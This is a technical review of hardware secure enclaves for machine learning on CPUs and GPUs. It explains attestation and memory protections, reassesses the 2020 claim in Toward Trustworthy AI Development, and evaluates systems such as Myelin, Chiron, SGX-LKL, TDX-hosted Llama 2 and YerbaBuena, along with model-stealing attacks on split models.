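# Secure enclaves for machine learning on CPUs and GPUs: what has been demonstrated and where it falls short

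## What a secure enclave guarantees, and the 2020 claim about machine learning

A secure enclave, often called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is an isolated execution environment that a processor enforces in hardware. Code inside it can work on private data while the operating system, the rest of the machine and the machine's administrators can neither read that data nor alter it undetected. The processor can also prove to a remote party which code the enclave is running. Intel and AMD build versions into their server processors, and the large cloud companies rent out machines that have them.

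Enclaves are meant to protect data while a processor computes on it. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before computing on it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article on AMD's design, compares the cloud customer to a tenant who expects the landlord not to snoop. In a conventional rented machine, no hardware prevents the provider from doing so. A software bug, a malicious employee or a stray crash dump can expose the data, often without anyone noticing. Homomorphic encryption avoids the problem by computing on data while it is still encrypted, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts its running time at up to 10,000 times the normal. An enclave is a faster compromise that decrypts the data, but only inside the chip.

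An enclave is meant to shut out the host, which is the machine around it together with that machine's operating system, operator and hypervisor (the software that divides one physical computer among several virtual ones). Designers assume the host is hostile. In the white paper on its SEV-SNP technology, AMD (2020) treats the start-up firmware, the hypervisor, the device drivers, other customers' virtual machines and all plug-in devices as malicious and possibly working together. A hostile operator can always refuse to run the customer's work, and AMD does not try to prevent this, so enclaves do not guarantee availability.

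### One request, step by step

Costan and Devadas's *Intel SGX Explained* gives the example of a cloud service that processes confidential medical images. A hospital might want to use such a service without letting the cloud operator see the scans.

The host first loads the service's program into the enclave. The host can read the program, but this is harmless because it contains no secrets yet. As the code loads, the processor computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. Once loading ends, the processor fixes the hash, which is called the measurement, M.

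The hospital's computer and the enclave then agree on a secret key over a line that the host can overhear. The hospital picks a random number A and sends gᴬ, computed in a kind of arithmetic where nobody knows a practical way to work back from gᴬ to A. The enclave picks its own number B and replies with gᴮ and a signature over gᴬ, gᴮ and M together, made with the chip's attestation key. The host cannot reuse an old signature, because gᴬ is new each time. It also cannot replace gᴮ with its own number and pose as the enclave, because the signature covers gᴮ.

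The hospital uses a certificate from the manufacturer to check that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, and it compares the measurement M with the value it expects for the program it agreed to use. If a dishonest host loads a different program, the chip will still sign that program's measurement correctly, but the measurement won't match the expected value and the hospital will send nothing.

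If everything matches, each side raises the number it received to its own secret power. Both get gᴬᴮ, which is their shared key. The hospital encrypts the key to its images with this shared key and sends it to the enclave. The enclave decrypts and processes the images inside the chip and encrypts the results before they leave. The code that receives and stores the encrypted uploads can run outside the enclave because it never handles readable data.

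This signed statement about the running code is called remote attestation. In AMD's version, a small security processor on the chip, separate from the main cores, takes the measurement and signs the report. The customer's virtual machine can put a hash of its public key into a 512-bit field of that report. A key server checks the report and releases the key that decrypts the machine's disk. AMD derives the signing key partly from the version numbers of the chip's current firmware, so a processor running old, vulnerable firmware cannot pass for a patched one.

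A secure enclave's guarantees depend on the root of trust, the key and circuitry on the chip from which attestation and secure start-up derive. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) describes Intel's single-processor scheme, in which each processor carries two root keys in fuses. Intel keeps a copy of one of them so that it can issue certificates for keys derived from it. The customer therefore no longer has to trust the cloud operator, but does have to trust the chip maker to build the hardware properly and protect its records. The attestation signature establishes which program started, but not whether that program behaves well.

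### Part of a program, or a whole virtual machine

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. A smaller base has fewer places where a bug could break the guarantee. Enclave designs differ most in how much of the customer's own software they include in it.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, isolate part of a single program in an enclave, which holds the private data and the code that works on it. The operating system and the rest of the program stay outside, which keeps the trusted computing base small. Programmers originally had to split their software into protected and unprotected parts, which was awkward. Each crossing between the two takes roughly 20,000 to 40,000 processor cycles, according to *SecScale* (Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024). Many developers now use a library operating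 system such as Gramine, a thin layer inside the enclave that intercepts a program's requests to the outside and lets most existing code run without a rewrite.

A confidential virtual machine protects an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. AMD's SEV-SNP has done this on server processors since early 2021, and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) arrived later, with the fourth generation of Xeon. Applications can run inside without being recompiled. Chrapek and colleagues ran the same language models under Intel's SGX and TDX, and found TDX considerably easier to work with for complex software. However, the trusted computing base is much larger, because a flaw anywhere in the guest operating system can undermine the protection. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) lists what else a TDX customer has to trust: the processor, a management module signed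 by Intel, the loaders for that module, and a set of SGX enclaves used for attestation. Because TDX relies on these enclaves, it inherits some of SGX's weaknesses.

### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Enclaves can offer three guarantees about memory. Confidentiality means outsiders cannot read the data. Integrity means they cannot alter data or results without detection. Freshness means the enclave always reads the latest value it wrote to a memory location.

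Freshness is the least obvious of these guarantees, and chip makers no longer fully provide it. An attacker who cannot decrypt memory can still copy its encrypted contents and put them back later. The old contents are genuine, so they decrypt properly and pass a simple check for tampering. If an enclave stores the number of queries a customer has left, an attacker can return that number to an earlier value by restoring an old copy of the memory.

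The original SGX blocked this replay attack with counters. Each block of protected memory had a counter that went up with every write and was used to encrypt the block. A tree of authentication codes tied all the counters to a single value on the chip, where an attacker could not reach it. The tree added a lot of overhead. Checking a value could require fetching several more from memory, and Sunny and colleagues calculate that counters for 512 GB of memory would take up more than 8 GB. Intel kept the protected region at 256 MB or less.

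Intel removed the tree for its 2021 servers. According to Johnson and colleagues, who are Intel engineers, the old and new versions both protect confidentiality, integrity and freshness against hostile software. The old version also protected all three against someone with physical access to the memory. Against that attacker, the new version protects only confidentiality, and only if the attacker sees the encrypted data once and cannot watch it change. To stop software attacks without the tree, the new design marks enclave data with a spare bit in the server's error-correcting memory. An ordinary read of a marked line returns a fixed dummy value. If the enclave detects that something else has overwritten one of its lines, the processor shuts SGX down.

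Protected memory then grew to as much as 512 GB per processor, or 1 TB on a two-processor machine, according to a support page that Intel last reviewed in June 2026. The page calls this memory "integrity-protected", but going by the engineers' comparison, its integrity is protected only against attacks by software, not against attacks on the memory hardware.

AMD's SEV-SNP achieves a similar result differently, using a table that records the owner of every 4 KB page of memory. The processor refuses any write from a non-owner, so a virtual machine that reads one of its private pages should get the last value it wrote or an error, never an older value. AMD lists this as replay protection. It does protect against replay by a hostile hypervisor, but AMD places attacks on the memory bus of a running machine out of scope. Cheng and colleagues report that TDX has no defence against physical rollback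 of memory either.

| Design | What the enclave holds | Integrity against host software | Freshness against physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX, original | Part of a program | Yes | Yes |
| SGX, servers from 2021 | Part of a program | Yes | No |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Yes | No |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Yes | No |

Descriptions aimed at buyers often omit what is in the last column. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats one vendor's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", but the chip makers' own documents contradict it. Researchers have since used physical access to break several designs, by placing a circuit board between the processor and its memory.

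### Why machine learning strains the design

Intel designed SGX for small secrets, such as passwords, fingerprints and the keys to digital wallets, whereas neural networks are usually much larger.

A neural network stores what it has learned as weights, and the biggest version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, has 70 billion of them. At two bytes each, they take up 140 GB, more than 500 times the protected memory of the original SGX. When an enclave outgrew that memory, the host had to move encrypted pages out to ordinary memory and back, which took around 40,000 cycles each time. Sunny and colleagues simulated standard benchmark programs on a 128 MB enclave and found an average performance loss of 83% compared with the same processor without protection. With swapping alone the loss was 82%, and with the integrity tree alone it was 17%. The exact figures deserve some caution, because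 the researchers were promoting a rival design and did not simulate neural networks, but they show why Intel prioritized more memory over freshness.

Even on current servers, a model's size can slow it down. Chrapek and colleagues found that the 70-billion-weight model did not fit in the memory attached to one processor of their two-processor machine. Data passing between the processors had to go through an encryption unit, and responses took longer than the 200 milliseconds per word that they treated as a normal reading pace.

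Neural networks also require a lot of arithmetic, most of it in their linear layers, which multiply an input by a matrix of weights. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs nearly 17 million multiplications for each fragment of text, and a large model has hundreds of such layers. General-purpose processors are slow at this, although recent Intel chips have a matrix unit that speeds up language models by two to six times. Developers of large models therefore run these multiplications on an accelerator, such as a graphics processor (GPU).

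The most serious problem is that a CPU enclave protects only what is on the CPU, and the accelerator is usually a separate device connected by a bus. TDX, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, treats accelerators as outside the trust boundary and does not let them access private memory. To use one, the virtual machine has to copy data into shared memory, which the host can read. The virtual machine can encrypt the data first, which takes extra work and an extra copy, but the device must decrypt it before computing, and an ordinary GPU has no protected place to do so. Researchers have tried three approaches: keeping the whole model on the CPU, giving the accelerator only work that reveals little or that the enclave can check, and building an enclave into the accelerator.

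### The claim of April 2020

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) reviews these attempts. The report, written by people from OpenAI, several universities and other organisations, examines how AI developers could support their promises with evidence that outsiders can check. Section 4.1 covers secure hardware. An enclave could help a company show that it keeps users' data private, or that nobody can steal its model.

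They found that people had run machine learning in enclaves, with some loss of speed. The demonstrations had used CPUs and GPUs, or had handed parts of the computation to less secure hardware in a way that kept the result verifiable. None had used hardware "directly optimized for machine learning", such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). They also made the stronger claim that enclaves existed only on commodity hardware, meaning standard, unspecialised chips.

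Their explanation is mostly about money. Using an enclave on a commodity chip costs little, because the chip already exists and can meet the demands of most machine learning applications. The most advanced models need far more computation, which pushes developers towards specialised chips, where an enclave has to be built from scratch. Each new design needs fresh investment, spread over the number of chips produced. To use invented figures, $20 million of security engineering adds $2 to the price of each chip in a run of ten million, but $1,000 to each in a run of 20,000. Short chip generations and small batches therefore raise the cost per chip, and many makers of specialised chips were small firms without the resources of Intel or NVIDIA.

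Brundage and colleagues do not estimate these costs. The argument is stronger for a start-up making its first chip, which pays the full cost, than for a large firm that can reuse the same security circuitry across chip generations and so pays much less than the argument implies.

They also had a technical reason, which was that the enclave model may not apply to the layouts of some specialised chips, and these would need different security features altogether. They thought a guarantee that a model will never leave a particular chip, combined with remote attestation, was especially promising. They recommended that industry and academia either develop security features for AI accelerators or settle on good practice for using existing secure hardware.

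Whether the claim still holds depends partly on whether GPUs count as commodity hardware or as machine-learning hardware. Brundage and colleagues count them as commodity hardware, alongside CPUs, and name NVIDIA with Intel as an established chip designer. That was fair, because GPUs had a mass market in computer graphics. Data-centre GPUs have since become largely machine-learning products, and NVIDIA has built an enclave into them, beginning with the H100. The H100 is a counterexample to the claim if chips are classified by the work they mostly do, but not if GPUs are still classified as commodity hardware.

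Research has also moved past the 2020 claim. *SoK*, a survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, analyses 51 enclave designs for accelerators. The earliest dates from 2018, and 41 appeared in 2022 or later. GPUs are the most common target, but the list also includes designs for a TPU, Graphcore's IPU and several other neural-network processors. The statement about availability has held up better, since the survey also found that accelerator enclaves were not yet widely deployed. Most designs work with only one type of accelerator, and only 12 of the 51 have published source code.

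## Training and running models entirely inside CPU enclaves

The most direct way to protect a model is to run it entirely inside a CPU enclave, so that neither the data nor the weights reach an unprotected accelerator. Brundage and colleagues illustrate the overhead with a 2018 system called Myelin. In a footnote, they report that Myelin took 12.9 minutes per pass through the training data for ResNet-32, a small image classifier, compared with 12.3 minutes on an unprotected CPU. The classifier's accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 92.4% without protection. The original experiment doesn't really support concluding from these figures that an enclave adds very little training time or that it slightly lowers accuracy.

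### How Myelin trains a model

Hynes, Cheng and Song (2018), in *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data*, designed Myelin to let organisations, such as hospitals, train a model on their combined records without showing those records to each other. Each hospital uploads its data encrypted. Whoever wants the model starts an enclave, which uses remote attestation to prove to every hospital what code it is running. The hospitals then release their data to the enclave in fixed-size chunks. The enclave combines the chunks into a batch, runs the model on it, calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error (the gradient), and updates the weights. It repeats this until training ends. The data and weights are readable only inside the enclave.

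Myelin uses a compiler to produce a small library with only the operations a particular model needs, instead of loading a general machine-learning framework. The code that runs this library inside the enclave is about 1,500 lines long. Hynes and colleagues estimate that a standard numerical library on top of a library operating system would take more than 100,000 lines. The smaller program leaves less code to trust and fits into the enclave's limited memory.

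The enclave protects the hospitals' records during training, but the customer can query the finished model as often as it likes, and the model's answers can reveal information about those records. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) ranks attacks that exploit this by how much they recover. The mildest establish only whether a particular record was in the training data, while the worst reconstruct the record. An enclave can't prevent these attacks, because the information leaks through the model's legitimate output.

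Myelin therefore adds a second technique, differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the result. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and let A be the training procedure. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible outcomes R,

Pr[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ R] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ mean that anyone can learn less from the model about whether a record was used. Hynes and colleagues set ε to 4 and δ to 0.00001. This is a fairly loose guarantee, since e⁴ is about 55 and an outcome may therefore be up to 55 times as likely with a record as without it. To provide the guarantee, Myelin scales down any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no single image can move the weights far. It then adds random noise in proportion to that length.

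This noise explains the loss of accuracy. Hynes and colleagues also trained the same models in Myelin with differential privacy switched off, and ResNet-32 then reached 92.4%, the same as the unprotected version. A second classifier, VGG9, scored 89.5% both without protection and in Myelin without noise, but only 84.4% with noise. The noise would presumably reduce accuracy just as much on an ordinary processor. The 2020 footnote gives the two accuracy figures for ResNet-32 without mentioning the noise, so a reader could easily attribute the loss to the enclave.

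### What the 5% slowdown measures

The enclave slowed training by about 5% for ResNet-32, from 12.3 to 12.9 minutes a pass, and by about 9% for VGG9. Both figures compare a protected CPU with an unprotected one. Most developers would train an image classifier on a GPU, and Hynes and colleagues acknowledge that a single CPU is less efficient. For a developer who gives up a GPU to use a CPU enclave, the overhead also includes the difference in speed between the two processors. At 12.9 minutes a pass, the 75 passes Hynes and colleagues used for ResNet-32 take about 16 hours, for a training set of 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels.

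The 5% may also not include the overhead of the enclave hardware. Hynes and colleagues list one processor for all their experiments, Intel's Xeon E5-2690 v4, which belongs to the Broadwell generation. Hunt, Song and colleagues (2018) note in *Chiron* that SGX first appeared in the next generation, Skylake, so a Broadwell chip cannot run a real SGX enclave. Hynes and colleagues most likely used the simulation mode in Intel's development kit, which runs enclave programs without encrypting their memory. In that case, the 5% reflects Myelin's software and the added noise, but not the hardware protection. Their other results fit this reading. With the noise switched off, ResNet-32 took 11.4 minutes a pass in Myelin, faster than the unprotected baseline, so the two programs must have differed in more than their protection.

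### The 128 MB limit

On real hardware, memory was the main obstacle. Early SGX processors typically set aside 128 MB for enclaves, and Priebe, Muthukumaran and colleagues (2019) found in *SGX-LKL* that applications could use only about 90 MB of it. ResNet-32 fits easily because it has fewer than half a million weights. VGG16, a standard image classifier from 2014, has about 138 million weights, which take up more than 500 MB at four bytes each, or around six times the usable space.

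VGG16's weights fill roughly 135,000 pages of 4 KB each, which the host has to swap in and out when an enclave outgrows its protected memory. At around 40,000 cycles per move, paging for a single pass through the network would take more than five billion cycles, or nearly two seconds on a 3 GHz processor, not counting any arithmetic. Classifying several images together spreads the paging time across them, but their intermediate results also need protected memory. *Slalom* (2018) uses VGG16 running wholly inside SGX as the slow baseline that a GPU should improve on.

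Priebe and colleagues measured the effect of the limit by running standard benchmark programs on a real SGX processor. Three programs that needed little or moderate memory took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as without protection. Two that needed a lot of memory took 4 and 15 times as long. *Citadel* (2021), which describes a later system for training in SGX, reports a two- to threefold slowdown from memory encryption.

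These results are hard to reconcile with the best-known figure from Priebe and colleagues, who state in their abstract that SGX-LKL can protect the training of neural networks "with only a 21% overhead". They openly report that they got this figure by running SGX-LKL in software alone, with an emulated enclave of 12.5 GB, about 140 times the usable memory of their real one. The 21% is therefore their software's overhead on hardware that did not exist yet, which they emulated because they expected Intel to increase the memory limit.

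A program in an enclave relies on the host for files and network access, so the host can learn a lot from the program's requests or send back misleading answers. SGX-LKL reduces this risk by putting most of a Linux system inside the enclave. Ordinary programs run unmodified and use only seven kinds of request to the host, compared with 302 for an earlier system, Panoply. SGX-LKL also shuffles the blocks on the disk and issues dummy requests at a steady rate to hide what the program is really reading. With this protection switched on, the slowdown is sometimes far more than 21%. Image classification ran 15% to 79% slower than on an unprotected machine, depending on the model, and training spread over four machines fell to 34% of its normal speed.

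### Chiron: hiding the model from the customer as well

In Myelin, everyone can inspect the training code, but commercial services that train models for customers usually want to keep their methods secret. Attestation doesn't help a customer who isn't allowed to read the code, because that code could send the customer's data out of the enclave.

Chiron deals with this by running the provider's code in a sandbox inside the enclave, where the code can read the customer's data and choose a suitable model. Once it has seen the data, the code loses access to the network and storage. It can only pass a description of the model to a public toolchain, which compiles and trains the model. The customer has to trust the sandbox and the toolchain, but can check both. After training, Chiron encrypts the model with the customer's key, so the provider can store it but not read it.

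Chiron's timings also come partly from a model of the hardware. Chiron needed a second version of SGX that was not yet on sale, so Hunt and colleagues counted how often their program would have left the enclave and added three to four microseconds for each exit, a delay they had measured on a laptop. By this estimate, training an image classifier took 4% to 20% longer than on unprotected CPUs, with the largest slowdown when they divided the work among eight enclaves. For a larger test with 16 enclaves, Hunt and colleagues report a 16% slowdown in the text, but their table shows Chiron finishing slightly sooner than the unprotected version, in 38.9 hours against 39.8.

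Dividing the work also reduced accuracy. Each enclave trains on its own share of the data and exchanges updates with a central server. Chiron sends these updates at a fixed rate, because sending them as soon as each step finished could reveal something about the data through their timing. As a result, some updates are out of date when the server applies them. With eight enclaves on one machine and the slowest exchange rate, accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 88.5% for unprotected training divided in the same way. Faster exchanges recovered most of the loss but required more network traffic.

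Brundage and colleagues cite two works as demonstrations of machine learning on CPU enclaves. Entry 114 in their list, one of the two citations, appears to give Chiron's identification number with a different paper's authors and title, so anyone who searches for the listed title will probably miss Chiron.

### Memory access patterns

An enclave encrypts the contents of memory but does not hide which parts of memory the program uses. Under SGX, the host's operating system manages the enclave's memory and can see which 4 KB pages the enclave accesses. Hunt and colleagues cite earlier attacks that used this information to reconstruct images and the words of documents.

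In *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors*, Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues (2016) addressed this by rewriting learning algorithms to be data-oblivious, which means that they access memory in the same order whatever the data contains. For example, to pick the larger of two private numbers, a and b, an ordinary program compares them and follows one of two paths, and an observer may be able to tell which. An oblivious program uses an instruction that doesn't branch to set c to 1 if a is larger and to 0 otherwise, then calculates c × a + (1 − c) × b, so it does the same work whichever number is larger.

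Neural networks need fewer changes of this kind than most programs. Multiplying by a matrix of weights uses every weight in a fixed order, so it is already oblivious. Myelin builds on Ohrimenko and colleagues' methods for the remaining steps, such as picking the largest value in a patch of an image. It also adds tiny random numbers to the data, because processors handle values extremely close to zero more slowly and an attacker could measure the delay.

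Customers of a commercial service need to read its code to know it is oblivious. Chiron rules this out by keeping models secret, and Hunt and colleagues list access patterns among its limitations. Language models also have a weak point at their first step, when they convert each fragment of text into numbers by looking up a row in a table. The row's position in memory depends on the text, so unless the program reads the table obliviously, a host that can observe memory accesses closely enough may be able to work out parts of a prompt.

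### Language models on current servers

Intel's later servers removed the old memory limit but weakened physical security. They also added a matrix unit called AMX to each core. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights entirely inside enclaves on two such servers, each with two recent Xeon processors. They compared four set-ups: the bare machine, SGX with the Gramine library operating system, an ordinary virtual machine, and a virtual machine protected by TDX. They also rented an NVIDIA H100 GPU and ran the 7-billion-weight model on it with and without protection. The table shows the main overheads they measured.

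| Set-up | Compared with | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| SGX, one processor | Bare machine | 4.8–6.2% |
| Ordinary virtual machine, one processor | Bare machine | 1.8–5.4% |
| TDX, one processor | Bare machine | 5.5–10.7% |
| TDX, one processor | Ordinary virtual machine | 3.0–7.0% |
| TDX, two processors | Bare machine | 12.1–23.8% |
| SGX, two processors | Bare machine | Up to 230% |
| H100 with its enclave on | H100 with its enclave off | 4.4–7.5% |

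On a single processor, the overhead was modest, and responses took well under 200 milliseconds per word. Chrapek and colleagues found similar overheads, between 3.1% and 13.1%, for five other models with 6 to 8 billion weights. A complete system that searches documents and passes the results to a language model ran 6% to 7% slower under TDX. These figures were measured on real enclaves, unlike the headline figures for SGX-LKL and Chiron, though Intel supplied hardware and some of the funding. Chrapek and colleagues also left the slowest word fragments, about 0.64% of the total, out of their latency charts and attributed the delays to variation in memory encryption. A service that promises a maximum response time would need to count those fragments.

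The overheads for the H100 and the CPUs are measured against different baselines. Most of the CPU figures use a bare machine as the baseline, so for TDX they include the overhead of the virtual machine itself. The H100 was rented and was measured in a virtual machine both with and without protection. Its overhead of 4.4% to 7.5% is therefore most fairly compared with the 3.0% to 7.0% that TDX adds to an ordinary virtual machine. Although these percentages are similar, the H100 was much faster than the CPUs, with or without protection, provided the model fitted in its memory.

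Most of the problems appear when a model uses both processors. Each processor reaches its own memory faster than the other's, so software normally tries to keep data close to the cores that use it. Chrapek and colleagues found that the drivers for TDX and SGX ignored instructions about where to place data. SGX presented all the memory as a single pool and could put everything next to one processor. Poor placement and the encryption of traffic between the processors explain why the 70-billion-weight model responded so slowly. Better drivers could fix the placement, but the traffic would still be encrypted.

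The overhead also depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handles together. The processor has to read every weight from encrypted memory, but it can use each weight for all the requests in the batch. A two-byte weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per request, so a batch of b requests gives about b operations per byte of weights. Because the enclave mainly slows down memory access rather than arithmetic, its overhead takes up a smaller share of the running time as batches grow. In Chrapek and colleagues' tests, TDX's throughput overhead dropped to 2% at a batch size of 64. Longer prompts also reduced the overhead, up to about 2,048 tokens. Beyond that, the stored information about the prompt outgrew the processor's caches and the overhead rose again.

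AMX makes machine learning in CPU enclaves practical. It improved speed by only 1% to 4% for the smallest batches but by hundreds of percent for large ones, and it reduced TDX's latency overhead by up to 30%. An older server with an enclave but no AMX would be considerably slower.

### When a CPU enclave is cheaper than a GPU

A CPU can be cheaper to use than a faster GPU if the GPU would sit partly idle. Chrapek and colleagues calculated the cost of generating a million word fragments with the 7-billion-weight model, using Google's spot prices for CPU machines with 128 GB of memory. For single requests, the protected H100 cost up to twice as much as a CPU with TDX. The difference shrank as the batch grew, and the costs were about equal at a batch size of 128. Prompt length mattered even more. At a batch size of four, doubling the input length turned an 86% cost advantage for the CPU into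 a disadvantage of about 10%.

This favours CPU enclaves for a small model with light traffic and short prompts, such as a hospital's internal tool for sorting messages. A busy public service would process requests in large batches, which suit GPUs best. The crossover point depends on rental prices, and spot prices change often. CPUs also have an advantage when a model is too large for a single GPU, because the weights must then move between the GPU and the host, and encrypting that traffic makes it even slower. Chrapek and colleagues note that their CPU servers could hold the 70-billion-weight model, while one H100 could hold a model with around 30 billion weights.

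### Why frontier training is out of reach

None of this work comes close to training a large language model. Myelin, Chiron and SGX-LKL trained image classifiers that were small even for their time, and Chrapek and colleagues tested only running models that were already trained.

By a rough calculation, training the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on one CPU server would take about 266 years. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a fragment of text), and Meta used about two trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The estimate optimistically assumes that the server sustains 100 trillion operations a second. Training would also need about 1.1 TB of memory, since the usual method stores around 16 bytes per weight to hold the weights, gradients and running averages. That is slightly more than the 1 TB that SGX can protect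 on a two-processor server.

Finishing in three months would take more than a thousand of these servers, and they would have to exchange updates constantly, which enclaves do slowly. In Priebe and colleagues' tests, encrypting the traffic alone cut training on four machines to 52% of its normal speed, and Chrapek and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 90% for a standard method of network encryption. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and leading developers have since trained models with far more computation. CPU enclaves might be enough for adapting a small model to a company's private data, although Chrapek and colleagues did not test this. Protecting the training of a frontier model requires finding a way to use accelerators.

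## YerbaBuena: keeping only part of a model inside the enclave

One way to use an accelerator is to split the model, running the layers that handle sensitive data in the enclave and the rest on a faster, unprotected processor. *YerbaBuena* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) designs such a split for a customer who has trained an image classifier, runs it on a rented cloud server, and doesn't want the cloud operator to see the pictures that people submit. In the paper's example, a photograph of a Tesla's dashboard shows the car's speed, 53 miles an hour, and a map of the driver's route from San Francisco to Oakland.

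### How the split works

YerbaBuena divides a classifier with n layers into three parts. The first i layers, called the FrontNet, run inside an SGX enclave, and the remaining layers, called the BackNet, run outside it. The third part, the list of class names such as "sports car" or "cab", also stays in the enclave.

The customer encrypts the FrontNet and the class names before uploading them, but uploads the BackNet unencrypted. Once remote attestation succeeds, the customer sends the keys to the enclave. (The prototype skipped attestation, partly because of Intel's licensing procedure, and opened an encrypted connection instead.) The enclave decrypts each picture, runs it through the FrontNet and passes the output, called the intermediate values, to the BackNet. The BackNet returns a probability for each class. The enclave looks up the names of the most likely classes, encrypts them and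 sends them to the user. The operator can see which class number scored highest, and so can tell when two pictures fall into the same class, but cannot see the class names.

Gu and colleagues argued for two reasons that the intermediate values would not reveal the picture. First, the early layers of a classifier respond to edges and contours, so their output can still look like the picture, but later layers respond to more abstract features. A late enough cut therefore exposes nothing that a person would recognize. Second, although the intermediate values still contain the information that the BackNet needs to classify the picture, the known methods for reconstructing a picture from them require either the FrontNet's weights or many examples of pictures paired with their intermediate values. The enclave hides the weights and rejects any picture not encrypted with a legitimate user's key,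 so the operator can't produce the pairs. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (2018) applies the same split to training and relies on the same argument.

### Choosing the cut

To find where the resemblance ends, Gu and colleagues turned each layer's output into a set of images and showed them to a second classifier. If it assigned an intermediate image to much the same classes as the original picture, they counted the two as similar. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

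D(p‖q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ),

where pₖ is the probability of class k for the original picture and qₖ is its probability for the intermediate image. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. For each layer, they kept the smallest divergence, because one revealing image is enough for an attacker. They compared it with the divergence for a guess that gives every class the same probability, which represents an attacker who knows nothing. The customer can cut the model at a layer if that layer and all later ones stay above this baseline.

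The condition on later layers matters for networks with shortcuts, such as DenseNet, where some layers receive the output of much earlier ones. In DenseNet, the smallest divergence at layer 4 was 5.24, well above the baseline of 3.00, but at layer 5 it fell to 2.27. The first safe cut was at layer 21.

| Model | Layers | Layers in the enclave | Share of arithmetic in the enclave | Highest possible speed-up |
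|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet Reference | 17 | 4 | 20.9% | 4.8 times |
| Extraction | 28 | 3 | 10.9% | 9.2 times |
| DenseNet | 306 | 21 | 30.3% | 3.3 times |

The last column is one divided by the share of arithmetic done in the enclave. This would be the speed-up over running the whole model on a CPU if the accelerator took no time, so the actual speed-up would be smaller.

Gu and colleagues did not measure a speed-up. They list only an Intel desktop processor for their tests, and both halves of the model apparently ran on it. With one layer in the enclave, YerbaBuena was 12% slower than the unprotected Extraction model on the same processor, and with ten layers it was 28% slower. Most of the slowdown came from starting the enclave, which a permanent service would do only once. With compiler settings that favour fast arithmetic, the overhead rose to between 1.64 and 2.54 times the baseline,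 probably because the enclave code didn't benefit from those settings.

### Whether the intermediate values hide the input

All such splits assume that the exposed part of the model reveals little about the protected part. The support for this assumption is mostly theoretical for YerbaBuena's inputs. Gu and colleagues reviewed two published methods of reconstructing pictures and argued that neither would work without access to the FrontNet, but they did not try any attack.

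Their similarity test also has weaknesses. It checks only whether a classifier recognizes one intermediate image at a time, while an attacker can combine all the images from a layer and train a program to interpret them. The test's baseline also depends on the input image, and Gu and colleagues give only one baseline value, so the published partition points seem to rest on a single photograph.

The FrontNet may also be hard to keep secret. Developers often fine-tune a public model, which means training it a little further on their own data, so the operator could use the public version's early layers as an approximate copy of the FrontNet. A user cooperating with the operator could also submit pictures with a valid key while the operator records the intermediate values. Gu and colleagues assume that keys do not leak, and they tested neither case.

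Language models can expose their users in a similar way. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) describes an attack called LeftoverLocals, which read data left behind in a GPU's local memory and used it to reconstruct a language model's responses. A split model that leaves the same data on an unprotected GPU would expose it to the host, although the attack did not target a split model.

### Stealing the weights with help from a public model

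The evidence about the weights is much stronger. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested five published systems that split a model to protect it on a customer's own device, where the customer is the attacker. The systems divide models in different ways, and the researchers set each one up as its designers recommended.

The attacker in these tests can read everything outside the enclave, download a public pretrained model with a similar structure, and have the protected model label some pictures, fewer than 1% as many as were in its training set. Zhang and colleagues combined the exposed weights with the public ones and trained the resulting model on the labeled pictures. They repeated this for three image classifiers and four datasets, and compared the stolen copies with those an attacker could make if the whole model ran in the enclave.

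| System | What the enclave holds | Accuracy of the stolen copy (whole model in enclave = 1) | Share of arithmetic the enclave needs to prevent theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 3.92 | 82% |
| Serdab | First four layers | 4.03 | 95% |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights | 3.91 | 91% |
| Soter | A random 20% of layers | 3.76 | 95% |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear layers, with the rest disguised | 4.28 | Not adjustable |
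| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 | – |

None of the five systems gave much protection. Serdab splits models the same way as YerbaBuena. For the ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the copy stolen from Serdab was right 93.9% of the time, compared with 95.9% for the unprotected model and 19.9% for an attacker facing a fully enclosed model. Zhang and colleagues also used the copies to guess whether pictures had been in the training data. Against Serdab they were right about 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing.

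This result doesn't break YerbaBuena's guarantee, which never covered the BackNet's weights, but it weakens the case that the input pictures stay private. A copy of Serdab's model can work almost as well as the original without the original's first four layers, which suggests that the public version of those layers is a good substitute. An attacker would need such a substitute to reconstruct YerbaBuena's input pictures.

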